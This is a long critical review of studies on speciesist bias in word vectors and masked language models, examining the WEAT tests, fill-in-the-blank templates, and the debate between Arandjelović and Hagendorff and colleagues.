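In 2022, Hagendorff and colleagues argued that biases in word vectors would carry over into trained language models and become fixed there. But models like GPT-3 learn their own vectors from other text instead of inheriting GloVe's, and companies then train chat models further on human preferences. Even a larger word list would therefore not have settled where a language model's biases come from. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that current models devalue farmed animals relative to both humans and non-farmed animals, as the 2022 argument would predict. It leaves the cause open, naming both the training text and the later training on human preferences as likely contributors.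 The vectors are decent evidence that the relevant patterns exist in English text, but only weak evidence of how those patterns reach a chatbot.

### Arandjelović's criticism and the reply

Ognjen Arandjelović, who works on computer vision and writes philosophy, published a two-page criticism, *Apropos of "Speciesist bias in AI"* (2023), in the same journal. Arandjelović found the results interesting but objected to the conclusions. Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer replied in July 2023.

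One of his objections is that the word associations have an obvious innocent explanation. People have bred companion animals for thousands of years to be cute and affectionate, so texts unsurprisingly describe them that way. This is a fair point about cute/ugly and perhaps about love/hate. It works less well for the Word2Vec test, because nobody bred dolphins for cuteness and breeding doesn't obviously explain a gap in words like "remarkable" or "brave".

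Arandjelović seems to have confused the two tests. He quotes the sentence about the Word2Vec result for positive adjectives, but his examples of the positive terms, "cute" and "love", come from the GloVe test and are not among the twenty adjectives. He makes a similar mistake with GPT-3, treating an answer that the researchers wrote into their prompt as the model's output.

Hagendorff and colleagues replied that they had tested "a plethora of adjectives and nouns", not just "cute" and "love", and had repeatedly found that farmed animals are associated with negative terms. They did test many words, but their claim about negative terms overstates what the vectors show. The test about minds had no farmed animals, and the Word2Vec test had no negative words. So among the three vector tests, only the GloVe test with opposites, which used the smallest vectors, compared farmed animals with negative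 terms. They also cite Leach and colleagues and Takeshita and colleagues, who used other methods. This is a better answer because those results don't depend on this one chart.

Arandjelović's more philosophical objection is that describing someone as cute does not give them greater moral worth. He finds a fluffy poodle cuter than a tarantula, but says this doesn't affect how much he values the experiences of either. Hagendorff and colleagues say they disagree, but they concede much of his point by accepting that we may assign the same moral worth to an ugly naked mole rat as to a beautiful caracal. They worry about how groups are described. If people keep attributing genius to white men and hardly ever to anyone else, this can combine with other social patterns until people presume that white men are superior.

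That is plausible, and it probably applies to animals too, since people seem readier to rescue a species they find charming. But it is a claim about how descriptions affect readers over time, which cosines between word vectors can't test. Arandjelović is right that getting from "farmed animals get fewer nice adjectives" to "the text gives their interests less weight" requires an argument. The reply's hypothesis is a reasonable way to fill that gap, but experiments on people would have to confirm it.

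They also disagreed about stereotypes. Arandjelović cited a review of research which found that most of the stereotypes studied are approximately correct, and that they have little effect on how people judge individuals about whom they have other information. Hagendorff and colleagues answered that this often doesn't hold and that it ignores structural discrimination. Their best point, on which they are clearly right, is that people who eat pork know nothing about the particular pig, so the review's finding about individuals doesn't apply. The question of accuracy is less settled, because neither a review of stereotypes about people nor the word vectors can establish whether unflattering ideas about pigs are correct.

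The two sides disagreed throughout about what "bias" means. Arandjelović misread Hagendorff and colleagues and accused them of assuming that any difference in treatment between species is unjust on its face. They pointed to a passage in their original paper saying that differences in capacities, such as feeling pain or planning for the future, can justify differences in treatment. They call it unfair to treat animals differently when their capacities and interests are the same or very similar.

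A narrower version of his objection holds up under Hagendorff and colleagues' own standard, which is that only unequal treatment of similar animals is unfair. By that standard, a word association is unfair only if the animals are similar in the relevant respect. The twenty adjectives include "intelligent", and the non-farmed group includes the dolphin. If writers call dolphins intelligent more often than they do hens, that may be because dolphins are more intelligent. To apply their standard, Hagendorff and colleagues would have had to match the animals first, for instance by comparing pigs with dogs on intelligence.

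Arandjelović's most concrete charge of empirical error is about the image classifiers, which did worse on animals in factory farms than on animals outdoors. He suggested that the indoor lighting and clutter might make the factory farm pictures harder for any classifier. Hagendorff and colleagues did not try to rule this out. They argued that a bias can have bad consequences whatever its cause, and compared this one to face recognition software that works less well for Black people. They added that knowing the cause makes the bias easier to fix.

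This is convincing for face recognition, because the software fails people whatever the cause, but much less so for word vectors, where the cause largely determines whether there is a bias against animals at all. If "pig" lies near "ugly" because people write contemptuously about pigs, the vectors reflect a contempt that Hagendorff and colleagues have reason to object to. If it lies there because people call each other pigs, the contempt is aimed at least partly at humans. If the cause is only word frequency, removing every unkind sentence about pigs from the training corpus would not change the result. Arandjelović did not raise this problem, or mention the missing negative adjectives or the lack of a significance test, so the reply did not have to address the strongest objections to the vector tests.

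## Concern and value across seven sources of English (Leach and colleagues, 2022)

Leach and colleagues applied WEAT to ordinary English and, unlike Hagendorff and colleagues, reported effect sizes with intervals. They tested whether people, in speech and writing, give humans a higher moral standing than other animals, and companion animals a higher standing than the rest.

Leach and colleagues measured moral standing with two scales, one running from indifference to concern and the other from worthlessness to value. They considered measuring intelligence or general positivity instead, but thought moral standing was more central to speciesism. Their scales therefore test speciesism more directly than positive adjectives would, provided that the closeness of an animal's name to "care" reflects how much people care about that animal.

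### Seven models and five groups of words

Four of the seven models were ready-made, and Leach and colleagues trained the other three themselves.

| Text | Approximate number of words | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, Wikipedia and news | 16 billion | fastText |
| Google News | 100 billion | Word2Vec |
| Wikipedia and newswire | 5.9 billion | GloVe |
| Twitter | 2 billion | GloVe |
| Film and television scripts, 1938–2020 | 8.75 million | fastText |
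| Books, 1820–1922 | 44 million | fastText |
| Speech, 1970–1991 | 11 million | fastText |

The speech comes from about 2,400 telephone calls (3 million words) and 6,500 conversations between parents and children. The children's average age was just under three. Parents often talk about cows with children this young, but these conversations probably reveal little about the moral standing of cows.

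FastText works like Word2Vec but also builds each word's vector from the strings of letters inside it. "Uncaring" therefore shares part of its vector with "caring", and "worthless" with "worth", although the words in each pair are at opposite ends of a scale. This overlap should blur the contrast rather than create one, so the results from the four of the seven models that use FastText are probably somewhat too small.

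The animals came from earlier psychological research on which species people feel moral concern for. The lists include singulars, plurals and names for the young:

- humans: 34 words, such as "person", "women" and "toddler"
- companion animals: 10 words for cats, dogs and horses
- appealing wild animals: 8 words for dolphins, chimps, bears and kangaroos
- farmed animals: 19 words for chickens, goats, sheep, pigs, turkeys, cows and ducks
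- unappealing wild animals: 11 words for snakes, snails, starfish, crocodiles, bats and frogs

Leach and colleagues knew of no published word lists for concern or value, so they made their own. They started with a few words for each idea and added related ones from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. The concern list has 29 words, including "care", "help", "sympathy" and "compassion", and the indifference list has 21, including "apathy", "disregard" and "neglect". The value list includes "precious" and "significant", and the opposite list includes "worthless" and "deficiency".

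As a partial check on the lists they had made themselves, Leach and colleagues repeated the comparison with existing lists of positive and negative words. Humans had the most positive associations, followed by companion animals, appealing wild animals, farmed animals and unappealing wild animals, though not all of the differences between these groups were significant.

### Pooling the seven results

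Each model gives its own effect size for each comparison. To combine them, Leach and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average that allows the true effect to differ between models:

pooled d = sum of (wᵢ × dᵢ) / sum of wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in model i, vᵢ is the uncertainty of that effect size, and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between models. The uncertainty depends mainly on how many animal and human words are compared, not on how much text the model was trained on. The model trained on 11 million words of speech can therefore get about as much weight as the one trained on 100 billion words of news.

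This study uses Cohen's d, which normally divides by the spread within the groups. The 2017 study divided by the spread of all the words together, so its d cannot exceed 2, while Cohen's d can. The two measures are close for effects of this size, and a Cohen's d of 1.04 would be roughly 0.9 on the 2017 formula.

In the table, a positive number means that the first group lies closer to concern or value. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

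| Comparison | Concern, d | Value, d |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, companion animals | 0.26 [−0.18, 0.70] | 0.42 [0.08, 0.77] |
| Humans, appealing wild animals | 0.86 [0.38, 1.35] | 0.59 [0.15, 1.02] |
| Humans, farmed animals | 0.58 [0.03, 1.12] | 1.04 [0.71, 1.37] |
| Humans, unappealing wild animals | 0.83 [0.11, 1.55] | 1.07 [0.56, 1.58] |
| Companion, appealing wild animals | 0.79 [0.37, 1.22] | 0.19 [−0.34, 0.72] |
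| Companion, farmed animals | 0.42 [0.04, 0.80] | 0.75 [0.22, 1.28] |
| Companion, unappealing wild animals | 0.70 [0.03, 1.37] | 0.79 [0.21, 1.37] |

These gaps are between averages, and the scores of the groups overlap a lot. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 1.04 means that a random human word scores higher on value than a random farmed-animal word about 77% of the time. For the gap of 0.42 between companion and farmed animals on concern, the figure is about 62%. If there were no difference, it would be 50%.

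Twelve of the fourteen differences are statistically significant, but several only just. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by fourteen, only four differences would remain significant. These include the gap in value between humans and farmed animals, but neither gap between companion and farmed animals (p = 0.031 for concern and 0.005 for value).

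The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The calculation treats "chicken", "chickens", "chick" and "chicks" as four separate pieces of evidence, and the ten companion words name only three kinds of animal. Pooling the seven models will not average out a quirk of one word, because they all use the same lists. "Bear" is worrying because it is also a common verb, and "bear" and "bears" make up a quarter of the words for appealing wild animals.

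### Farmed animals are not at the bottom

Leach and colleagues also compared the three groups of animals that are not pets. Farmed animals, such as pigs and chickens, were closer to concern than appealing wild animals, such as dolphins and chimps (d = 0.36 [0.04, 0.67]). Appealing wild animals scored higher on value, but the difference of 0.44 [−0.03, 0.91] was not quite significant. Farmed animals did not differ significantly from animals such as snakes, snails and bats on either scale, and the difference on value was only 0.09.

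The results look more like English favors pets than like it singles out farmed animals for contempt, since every other animal scores some way below pets. If English did single out farmed animals, they should score clearly below wild animals that people dislike and don't eat, but they don't. This pattern fits well with the second hypothesis of Leach and colleagues, which they named "companion animal speciesism". The ranking by Hagendorff and colleagues could not have shown this, because their non-farmed group had no unpopular animals.

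The concern result also doesn't match how later chat models behave. Jotautaitė and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they tested went along with statements about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens but almost always objected when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. If the concern scores predicted this behaviour, the models should have objected no more often for dolphins than for pigs.

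Humans and companion animals did not differ significantly on concern, but Leach and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the vectors represented the two in "largely the same way". The interval for the difference runs up to 0.70, which is larger than the measured gap between humans and farmed animals. The researchers calculated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting differences of 0.60 to 0.95, depending on the groups, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

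Leach and colleagues suggest that the concern and value scales measure different forms of moral standing. People live with pets and look after them, which could explain pets' high concern scores. People might value dolphins for their intelligence or beauty without having any relationship with one. This could also explain why farmed animals score higher than dolphins on concern, since farmers feed sheep, treat their illnesses and help them give birth. But in that case the concern scale partly measures whether an animal depends on people, and a pig in a factory farm depends on people completely.

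### The comparison with rubbish

For comparison, Leach and colleagues scored twelve words for worthless objects, including "rubble", "dust", "junk" and "garbage". Humans scored higher than these objects by d = 1.30 [0.44, 2.15] on concern and 1.35 [0.77, 1.92] on value. The gap between humans and farmed animals on value was 1.04, about three-quarters of the gap between humans and objects. On concern, it was less than half. These fractions are rough, because the spread used to calculate d differs for each comparison, and the paper reports no direct test of animals against objects.

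The benchmark is also not entirely neutral. "Junk" and "trash" are near-synonyms of "worthless", so their low value scores follow partly from what the words mean. The score for "stone" could be too high, since "precious" is on the value list and people write about precious stones. Ordinary objects such as chairs and spoons would have been a better comparison, because they would show whether the vectors for pigs resemble those for things in general rather than those for things people throw away.

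Across words, the concern and value scores correlated at 0.60 [0.34, 0.78]. Leach and colleagues take this as a sign that both reflect moral standing. The correlation is consistent with that, but the scales share only a little over a third of their variation. Some of this shared variation could come from word frequency, because both scales contrast common words ("help", "important") with rare ones ("unaffectionate", "inutility"), and frequency can distort cosines.

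This worry has a precedent in research on race. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found that WEAT scores predicted regional differences in anti-Black bias only through the frequency of the names. The main analysis of animals does not control for word frequency. "People" and "man" are much more common than "goat", and this difference could explain part of the gap between humans and farmed animals.

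### What closeness to "care" and "value" shows

Words for people can appear near concern words because people give care as well as receive it. In "The nurse helped the patient", both people are near "help", though only the patient is an object of concern. This is a significant problem because twelve of the 29 concern words are forms of "help", "aid" and "assist".

Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person?*, used "help" in almost the opposite way. They measured how far texts describe something as having agency (the capacity to plan, choose and act) and experience (the capacity to feel), and put "help" on the agency list. If words for humans lie near "help" because humans do the helping, part of the concern gap between humans and animals shows only that humans act on purpose more often than animals do. This problem affects the comparison between companion and farmed animals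 less, although guide dogs do help people.

The choice of human words probably affects the scores too. Sixteen of the 34 refer to children or teenagers, whom adults have a particular duty to look after. Phrases like "child care" would raise the human score for concern even if English texts expressed equal concern for adult humans and adult pigs. The animal lists also include young, with kittens and puppies among the companion animals and lambs, calves and chicks among the farmed ones, but "lamb" is also a meat and "calf" a part of the leg.

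Other words on the lists have unintended meanings or associations. "Concerning" is often a formal word for "about", and "aids" is also a disease in vectors that ignore capital letters. A charity's appeal for neglected horses expresses concern, but it moves "horse" towards "neglect", which is on the indifference list. The lists are so long that no single word can change the result much, but nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

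"Value" can mean market value, which probably works against the hypothesis. Farmers and newspapers often discuss what cattle and sheep are worth, and this should move farmed animals closer to the value words. They scored low anyway, which makes the value result more convincing in one respect, though a high score would not have meant much, since a cow may be valuable only as beef. The opposite list has a problem that favours the hypothesis. It includes "deficiency", "deficient" and "lack", which are normal words in writing about animal feed, where saying that a lamb has a mineral deficiency does not imply that it is worthless.

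Researchers disagree about how far to trust such measures in general. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (2023), a review in the same journal, concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations measured stereotypes conveyed*, argue that nobody has properly shown that the scores match the meaning readers take from a text, and propose survey experiments to test whether they do.

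Ash and colleagues ran a check of this kind, using 3,181 survey responses. For 31 people and animals, the word-vector ranking correlated with the survey ranking at 0.83 for experience and 0.58 for agency. Across all 255 words in the survey, which included many objects, the correlations fell to 0.36 and 0.40. A similar check for concern would be simple, because psychologists have already asked people how much they care about many of these species. Until someone does it, the value scale seems safer for comparing humans with farmed animals than the concern scale, which is hard to interpret.

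### How far the seven models agree

In meta-analysis, I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. Leach and colleagues assumed an I² of 20% when planning the study, but the actual values ranged from 14% to 84%. The models' results differed significantly in half of the comparisons between companion animals and other animals.

Leach and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how the bias varied between sources, such as stronger bias in books than on Twitter, and declined to say whether the results depend on the medium. But they also write that their hypotheses "were confirmed across conversation, TV, films, books, and the Internet". This claims too much, because a significant average over seven models does not mean that each one shows the effect. Two of the seven were also trained on text that includes Wikipedia, so they are not fully independent.

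### Later studies and other languages

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication as of late 2026, although the data and analysis script are public. The closest follow-up, by three of the same four researchers, is *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023). They applied a shorter version of the concern and indifference lists to vectors trained on English books from each decade between the 1830s and the 1990s, and scored 84 words in six groups, from family members to landscapes.

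Concern scores rose modestly overall, by 0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time [0.05, 0.18]. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for how positive the language was and how often the words appeared. They report no separate trend for animals and do not compare pets with farmed animals, although their fourteen animal words include "dog", "pig", "cow" and "chicken". For a check on two other collections of text, they used fewer words and left out "pig", "cow" and "chicken".

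The average scores are harder to reconcile with the 2022 conclusions. Family members scored highest at 1.48, followed by allies and colleagues at 0.80 and animals at 0.62. Marginalised people, a group that included "beggar", "disabled", "Jew" and "woman", scored 0.29, and outsiders such as "stranger" and "enemy" scored −0.49. So whether humans score above animals depends on which humans the researchers choose. The 2022 list favoured humans because it included many words for babies and toddlers.

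Ash and colleagues went back further, to the 1820s, using American texts. Relative to wild animals, domesticated animals gained in experience but not in agency, and the rise became steeper after 1980. This fits growing concern for animals, but the domesticated group mixes cats and dogs with cows and pigs, so the gain may come mostly from pets. The wild group oddly included chickens and turkeys, but moving them did not change the result.

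Another reasonable way of tracking moral concern through old books shows the opposite trend. Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, counted morally universal terms in 15 million books from 1800 to 2000 and found a marked decline in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian, with a similar pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. However, he was not studying animals, and he counted words instead of measuring how close they are to other words.

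Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, distinguish whether people think of something in moral terms from whether the word for it appears near moral terms, which WEAT does not do. For example, "cigarettes" might appear near "law" without people thinking of cigarettes in moral terms. Their model uses data on which words people associate with each other to estimate how much people think of a concept in moral terms. Across all their concepts, these estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with a measure of how often a word appears near moral terms, but there was no significant correlation for diseases and political figures. Applying their method to "pig" and "dog" would show whether the concern scores reflect moral views or only which words appear near each other.

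All of the work on animals and concern is in English, which Leach and colleagues list as a limitation. Multilingual research with WEAT has tended to avoid the subject. Espana Bonet (2023) used only non-social tests, such as insects and flowers, because comparing languages requires associations that hold everywhere. Attitudes to farmed animals clearly vary, which is a good reason to study them separately. A Hindi test of "cow", for example, might give very different results from an English one.

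Leach and colleagues also note that word vectors miss grammar and metaphor, such as calling an animal "it", and that their study cannot show whether these patterns affect how people think. The evidence they cite for an effect is indirect, including research suggesting that people learn social attitudes partly from which words go together. Two of the team, Leach and Dhont, later ran experiments on wording, reported in *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*. They asked 1,409 British adults about people who call an animal "someone" instead of "something". Meat eaters and most vegetarians were less keen to get to know such a person. The experiments measured opinions of the speaker, so they do not show whether hearing "someone" makes people care more about the animal.

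## Fill-in-the-blank templates with 46 animal names (Takeshita and colleagues, 2022)

In 2022, Takeshita and colleagues put each animal's name into two kinds of sentence and compared the words that four masked language models predicted for a blank. Every test with word vectors so far began with words that the researchers picked, such as "cute" and "ugly" or "care" and "neglect", but this study used no such list. None existed for bias against animals, and the team doubted that they could hire people to compile one, because most people see nothing wrong with "slaughter" in a sentence about meat.

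The two larger models, BERT and RoBERTa, have more than 300 million parameters each. DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate BERT, has 65 million, and ALBERT has only 18 million because its layers all share the same parameters. All four are much older than the chat models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested in 2025, which reliably recognised speciesist statements but often failed to condemn them.

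### Choosing the names

Takeshita and colleagues took the names from a website that lists animals from A to Z. They kept one-word names that appear more than 20,000 times in English Wikipedia, which left 46, including "human". "Horse" is the most common, with 194,363 appearances. "Pig" (25,273) and "cow" (22,563) are close to the cutoff, and "goat" is not among the 46.

This rule leaves little reason to suspect that the researchers chose animals to suit the result, but it includes names that usually refer to something else. "Bombay" and "persian" are cat breeds, "newfoundland" is a dog breed and "tang" is a fish, and Wikipedia surely doesn't mention any of these animals 20,000 times. "Turkey" appears more than five times as often as "chicken", presumably because of the country.

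The researchers kept the ambiguous names because they could not know in advance which meanings the models had learned. For some of these names, the results fairly clearly reflect something other than the animal, so they are weak evidence of how the model treats animals. When a sentence called a seal "it", "this" or "that", the words whose probability rose most in BERT were "stamped", "forged", "valid", "void" and "binding". For "crane" they included "loading" and "rotating", and for "persian" they were mathematical terms such as "convex" and "symmetric".

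### From probabilities to lists of words

The templates are the two human and six object sentences from the 2021 pilot, such as "She is a pig who is ___" and "It is a pig which is ___". Takeshita and colleagues expected the words in the blank to differ between animals that people usually call "it", such as pigs, and those they often call "she" or "he", such as dogs.

For each word w in the model's vocabulary, they averaged its probability over the six object sentences and over the two human sentences, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

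r(w) = log (mean p(w) in object sentences / mean p(w) in human sentences)

A positive r means that the word is more probable when the sentence treats the animal as an object. They then applied two filters. The first drops a word if both averages are below 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is about 0.00003 for BERT. The second uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the log ratios to compute a z-score:

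z(w) = (r(w) − μ) / σ

It drops every word whose z-score lies between −1.96 and 1.96. This example for "pig" uses invented numbers, with μ = 0.2 and σ = 1.5.

| Word | Object sentences | Human sentences | r | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slaughtered | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 4.61 | 2.94 | kept |
| clumsy | 0.0001 | 0.005 | −3.91 | −2.74 | kept |
| purring | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | −3.00 | −2.13 | dropped, too rare |
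| ugly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.13 | dropped, no change |

"Ugly" is by far the most probable word in both kinds of sentence, but the method discards it. If a model always filled the blank after "pig" with an insult, whatever the pronoun, the test would not detect it. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect words associated with an animal's name regardless of the pronoun. The test is therefore much better suited to studying the effect of pronouns than to measuring how a model describes pigs overall.

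Although 1.96 is a common threshold in significance tests, here it only selects the words with the most extreme log ratios. If the log ratios followed a bell curve, the cutoff would keep the most extreme 5% of words, however small the changes were. Nobody tested whether a given change was larger than chance would produce, or whether it would still appear with a slightly different set of sentences.

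### Which animals share their words

After the filters, each name has a set of words, S. To compare two names, Takeshita and colleagues calculated the token match rate (TMR), which divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set:

TMR(i, j) = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / min(|Sᵢ|, |Sⱼ|)

Suppose "pig" has 200 words, "chicken" has 150, and they share 120. Their TMR is 120/150 = 0.8, and the distance between them is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If "dog" has 100 words and shares 40 with "pig" and 35 with "chicken", its distances are 0.6 and 0.65. The clustering method first joins the closest pair, "pig" and "chicken", then adds "dog" at the average of its two distances, 0.625. Repeating this for all 46 names produces a tree.

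In Takeshita and colleagues' tree for BERT, "cow", "chicken", "pig" and "turkey" are side by side. In RoBERTa's tree, "chicken", "cow", "sheep" and "pig" are together, but "turkey" is some way off, between "crane" and "molly". The farmed animals are more scattered in the two smaller models' trees. In ALBERT's, for instance, eleven other names separate "pig" from "cow". These positions are only a rough guide, because flipping the branches of such a tree changes the order of the names but not the clusters.

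The researchers suggested that the smaller models might be worse at filling blanks, and checked this on 1,000 sentences from books. They used pseudo-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each word of a sentence when that word is hidden (lower is better). BERT scored 1.062, RoBERTa 1.105, DistilBERT 1.109 and ALBERT 1.113. The researchers concede that the ability to fill blanks does not explain why RoBERTa's clusters were tidier, since RoBERTa scored hardly better than the small models.

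The clusters are decent evidence that BERT and RoBERTa process the names of farmed animals in similar ways, but not that the models are biased against these animals. A model that had learned only neutral facts about farms would probably group the same names. It is also unclear what the animals in a cluster have in common, because the sets contain words that moved in either direction. "Pig" and "chicken" could match because both go with "slaughtered" in object sentences or because both go with "clumsy" in human ones. Dividing by the size of the smaller set is another problem, because a name with only ten words would be at distance zero from "pig" if all ten were also on the list for "pig".

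Takeshita and colleagues judged the trees by eye. A simple test would have been to compare the average TMR among farmed animals with the average TMR between farmed animals and other animals, then repeat the comparison with shuffled labels, as in WEAT.

### "Slaughtered", "harvested" and "sarcastic"

The published tables list the five words with the largest change for each name and each kind of sentence. This selection replaces an obscene verb with "[obscenity]".

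| Name | BERT, object sentences | RoBERTa, object sentences | BERT, human sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | slaughtered, [obscenity], stamped, reproduced, ripe | dried, freshwater, semen, polled, harvested | clumsy, mute, sarcastic, psychic, superhero |
| pig | [obscenity], stamped, slaughtered, reproduced, sin | polled, dried, harvested, yielded, peeled | clumsy, sarcastic, mute, cheerful, blonde |
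| turkey | stamped, slaughtered, beef, ripe, viable | dried, processed, ground, slaughtered, cached | mute, clumsy, psychic, sarcastic, deaf |
| dog | [obscenity, two forms], struck, violated, committed | terrestrial, itself, predatory, defined, armoured | sarcastic, Ninja, mute, bisexual, unnamed |
| human | ourselves, worth, ours, yours, our | extant, extinct, ours, yours, edible | bisexual, Ninja, sarcastic, blonde, lesbian |

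The best result in these tables is the instrumental association "slaughtered" in BERT, which is in the top five for six of the 46 names: "buffalo", "chicken", "cow", "pig", "rabbit" and "turkey". People eat all six, and a word assigned to names at random would be very unlikely to fit that pattern. In RoBERTa, "harvested", also an instrumental association, is almost as selective. It appears for "chicken", "pig" and "sheep", for "deer", "rabbit" and "pike", which people hunt or fish, and for "molly".

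Other words in the full tables look less convincing. "Dried" is in RoBERTa's top five for 17 names, including "bat", "rat", "fly" and "snail". "Ripe" appears in BERT for "chicken" and "turkey", but also for "cat", "horse" and "beetle". "Polled", which describes cattle or sheep without horns, appears in RoBERTa for "chicken", "lion" and "wolf". Neither smaller model has "slaughtered" in its top five for any animal. However, DistilBERT has "edible" for chickens, cows and pigs, as well as for bears and wolves, and ALBERT has "sliced" and "crisp" for turkeys.

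The obscenities appear in BERT's top five for 21 names and come first for "dog", "cat" and "horse", so they are not specific to farmed animals. None appear in the other three models' top fives, which suggests that they reflect BERT more than English in general.

Like the pilot's lists, the tables rank words by change, not by how likely they are. They also include only five words per list, so "slaughtered", which is not in BERT's list for "sheep", could be sixth for "sheep" and also sixth for "dog".

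### The comparison with "human"

Takeshita and colleagues included "human" partly to check the templates. They argued that because "human" attracted few of the unflattering words, the template alone could not have caused the bias. This argument fails for BERT's human sentences. "Sarcastic", "Ninja" and "bisexual" are in BERT's top five for both "human" and "dog", and "sarcastic" is in the top five for 37 of the 46 names. The template seems to prompt "sarcastic" for almost any noun.

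The argument works better for the object sentences, where BERT's words for "human" are mostly pronouns and have nothing to do with slaughter. But RoBERTa's list for "human" includes "edible", probably because of the sentence frame rather than an association between humans and food, as with "measurable" in the pilot. "This is a ___ that is edible" is a normal way to describe a mushroom, for example.

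The researchers could have corrected for this by subtracting the log ratio for a neutral noun from the log ratio for each animal. If "slaughtered" became 100 times as probable in object sentences about pigs, and 50 times as probable when the noun was "animal", only a factor of two would be specific to pigs. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) use a similar correction for gender in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*. They divide the probability of a gendered word by its probability when the trait word is also hidden.

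### More negative words in the human sentences

Takeshita and colleagues predicted that models would fill the object sentences, which treat animals as things, with more negative words. To test this, they used VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, to score the words that had passed the filters. VADER rated most of the words neutral. Contrary to the prediction, the share of negative words was larger in the human sentences for RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT, but not for BERT.

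The researchers took this as a sign that the models describe animals negatively even in sentences that refer to them as if they were people. This interpretation makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because negative words in the object sentences would have confirmed it too. A simpler explanation is that "who is ___" is usually followed by a word about character, and such words tend to be either praise or criticism. RoBERTa's top five for "pig" in human sentences are "romantic", "selfish", "optimistic", "jealous" and "arrogant". "That is ___" more often leads to a factual description, such as "endemic" or "freshwater". This would also explain why the object sentences had more neutral words in all four models. Running VADER on the words for "person" would have shown how much of the difference comes from the grammar.

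The researchers also noticed that VADER scores "killed" as negative but "slaughtered" as neutral. They suggest that this is a speciesist bias in VADER, but a simpler explanation is that "slaughtered" is missing from its dictionary. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate about 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons out of context on a scale from −4 to 4. They kept the roughly 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too much. A neutral score therefore usually means that a word is not in the dictionary, and perhaps nobody ever rated "slaughtered". VADER was also designed for social media posts, where people seldom complain about slaughterhouses.

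VADER does not count "slaughtered" as negative, which affects the comparison. Counting it would add negative words to the object sentences for farmed animals, where the word is most common. This might not reverse the result, since the test covered all 46 names and "slaughtered" is only one word. But VADER was a poor choice for detecting instrumental associations. It is better at detecting pejorative ones, such as "selfish" and "arrogant", which appeared mostly when the sentence used "she" or "he". This fits the idea that the two kinds of association have different origins.

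*Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) blurs this distinction when it sums up the earlier studies as showing that masked and large language models associate negative words with animals' names. For the four masked models, the VADER result is weak evidence for that claim.

### "She is a chicken who is ..."

People rarely write "She is a chicken who is", and when they do, they may well mean a person. "She is a chicken" is an insult, as Takeshita and colleagues noted in the pilot, and so are "he is a pig", "he is a rat" and "she is a cow". The human sentences are supposed to show how a model describes an animal when the wording is respectful, but for several names they may show how the model continues an insult to a human.

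The pilot contains more evidence that the models handled the sentences poorly. In its test of BERT, "who" rose most in probability in the human sentences. Its average probability there was 0.11, or about one in nine, for completions such as "She is a chicken who is who". "Clumsy" rose about fiftyfold, but only to 0.008. In RoBERTa, the words that rose included "married", "divorced", "lawyer" and "journalist", which suggests that the model was completing a sentence about a woman or a man and that the animal name had little effect.

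Fiction is the other likely source. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT were trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and RoBERTa's larger training corpus includes both. BookCorpus is a collection of about 11,000 self-published books, many of them romance, fantasy and science fiction, according to *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). In a novel about werewolves, it is normal for a wolf to be called "she". BERT's words for the human sentences include "psychic", "superhero", "fairy" and "Cinderella", RoBERTa's include "wizard" and "Paladin", and DistilBERT's include many references to witches. If these sentences lead the models to draw on fantasy novels, the gap between "it" and "she" partly reflects the difference between encyclopedias and fiction.

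The two kinds of sentence also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of "who". Going from "It is a chicken which is" to "She is a chicken who is" changes the opening pronoun, adds a sex and changes the relative pronoun. Comparing "This is a chicken which is" with "This is a chicken who is" would change only one word and make it much clearer that the sentence is about a bird. If "slaughtered" still became far less probable, that would be good evidence that "who" itself affects the prediction.

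Research on gender shows how much a template's wording can matter. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested a smaller version of RoBERTa with sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]". The model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. The figure rose to 67% when "is" was changed to "was", and fell to 6% with "can be described as". Takeshita and colleagues averaged over several pronouns, which helps a little, but all eight of their sentences have the same structure and tense.

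Shrestha and colleagues studied the same four families of models and also found that the template strongly affected the result. BERT showed gender bias with sentences like "my mother is cautious", but none with sentences that included the word "personality". For one trait in RoBERTa, significant bias appeared mainly in sentences that the model scored as natural, and rarely in odd ones. Shrestha and colleagues therefore give natural sentences more weight. An odd template can evidently hide a bias as well as create one, so the differences measured with "She is a chicken who is" could be either too large or too small.

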